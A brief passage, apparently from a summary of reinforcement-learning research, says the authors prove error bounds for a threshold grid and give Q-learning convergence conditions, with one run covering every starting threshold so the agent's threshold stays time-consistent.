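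They prove error bounds for this grid and give conditions under which Q-learning converges. As with planning on augmented states, a single run covers every starting threshold, so the agent does not keep a threshold that fits only its current plan.
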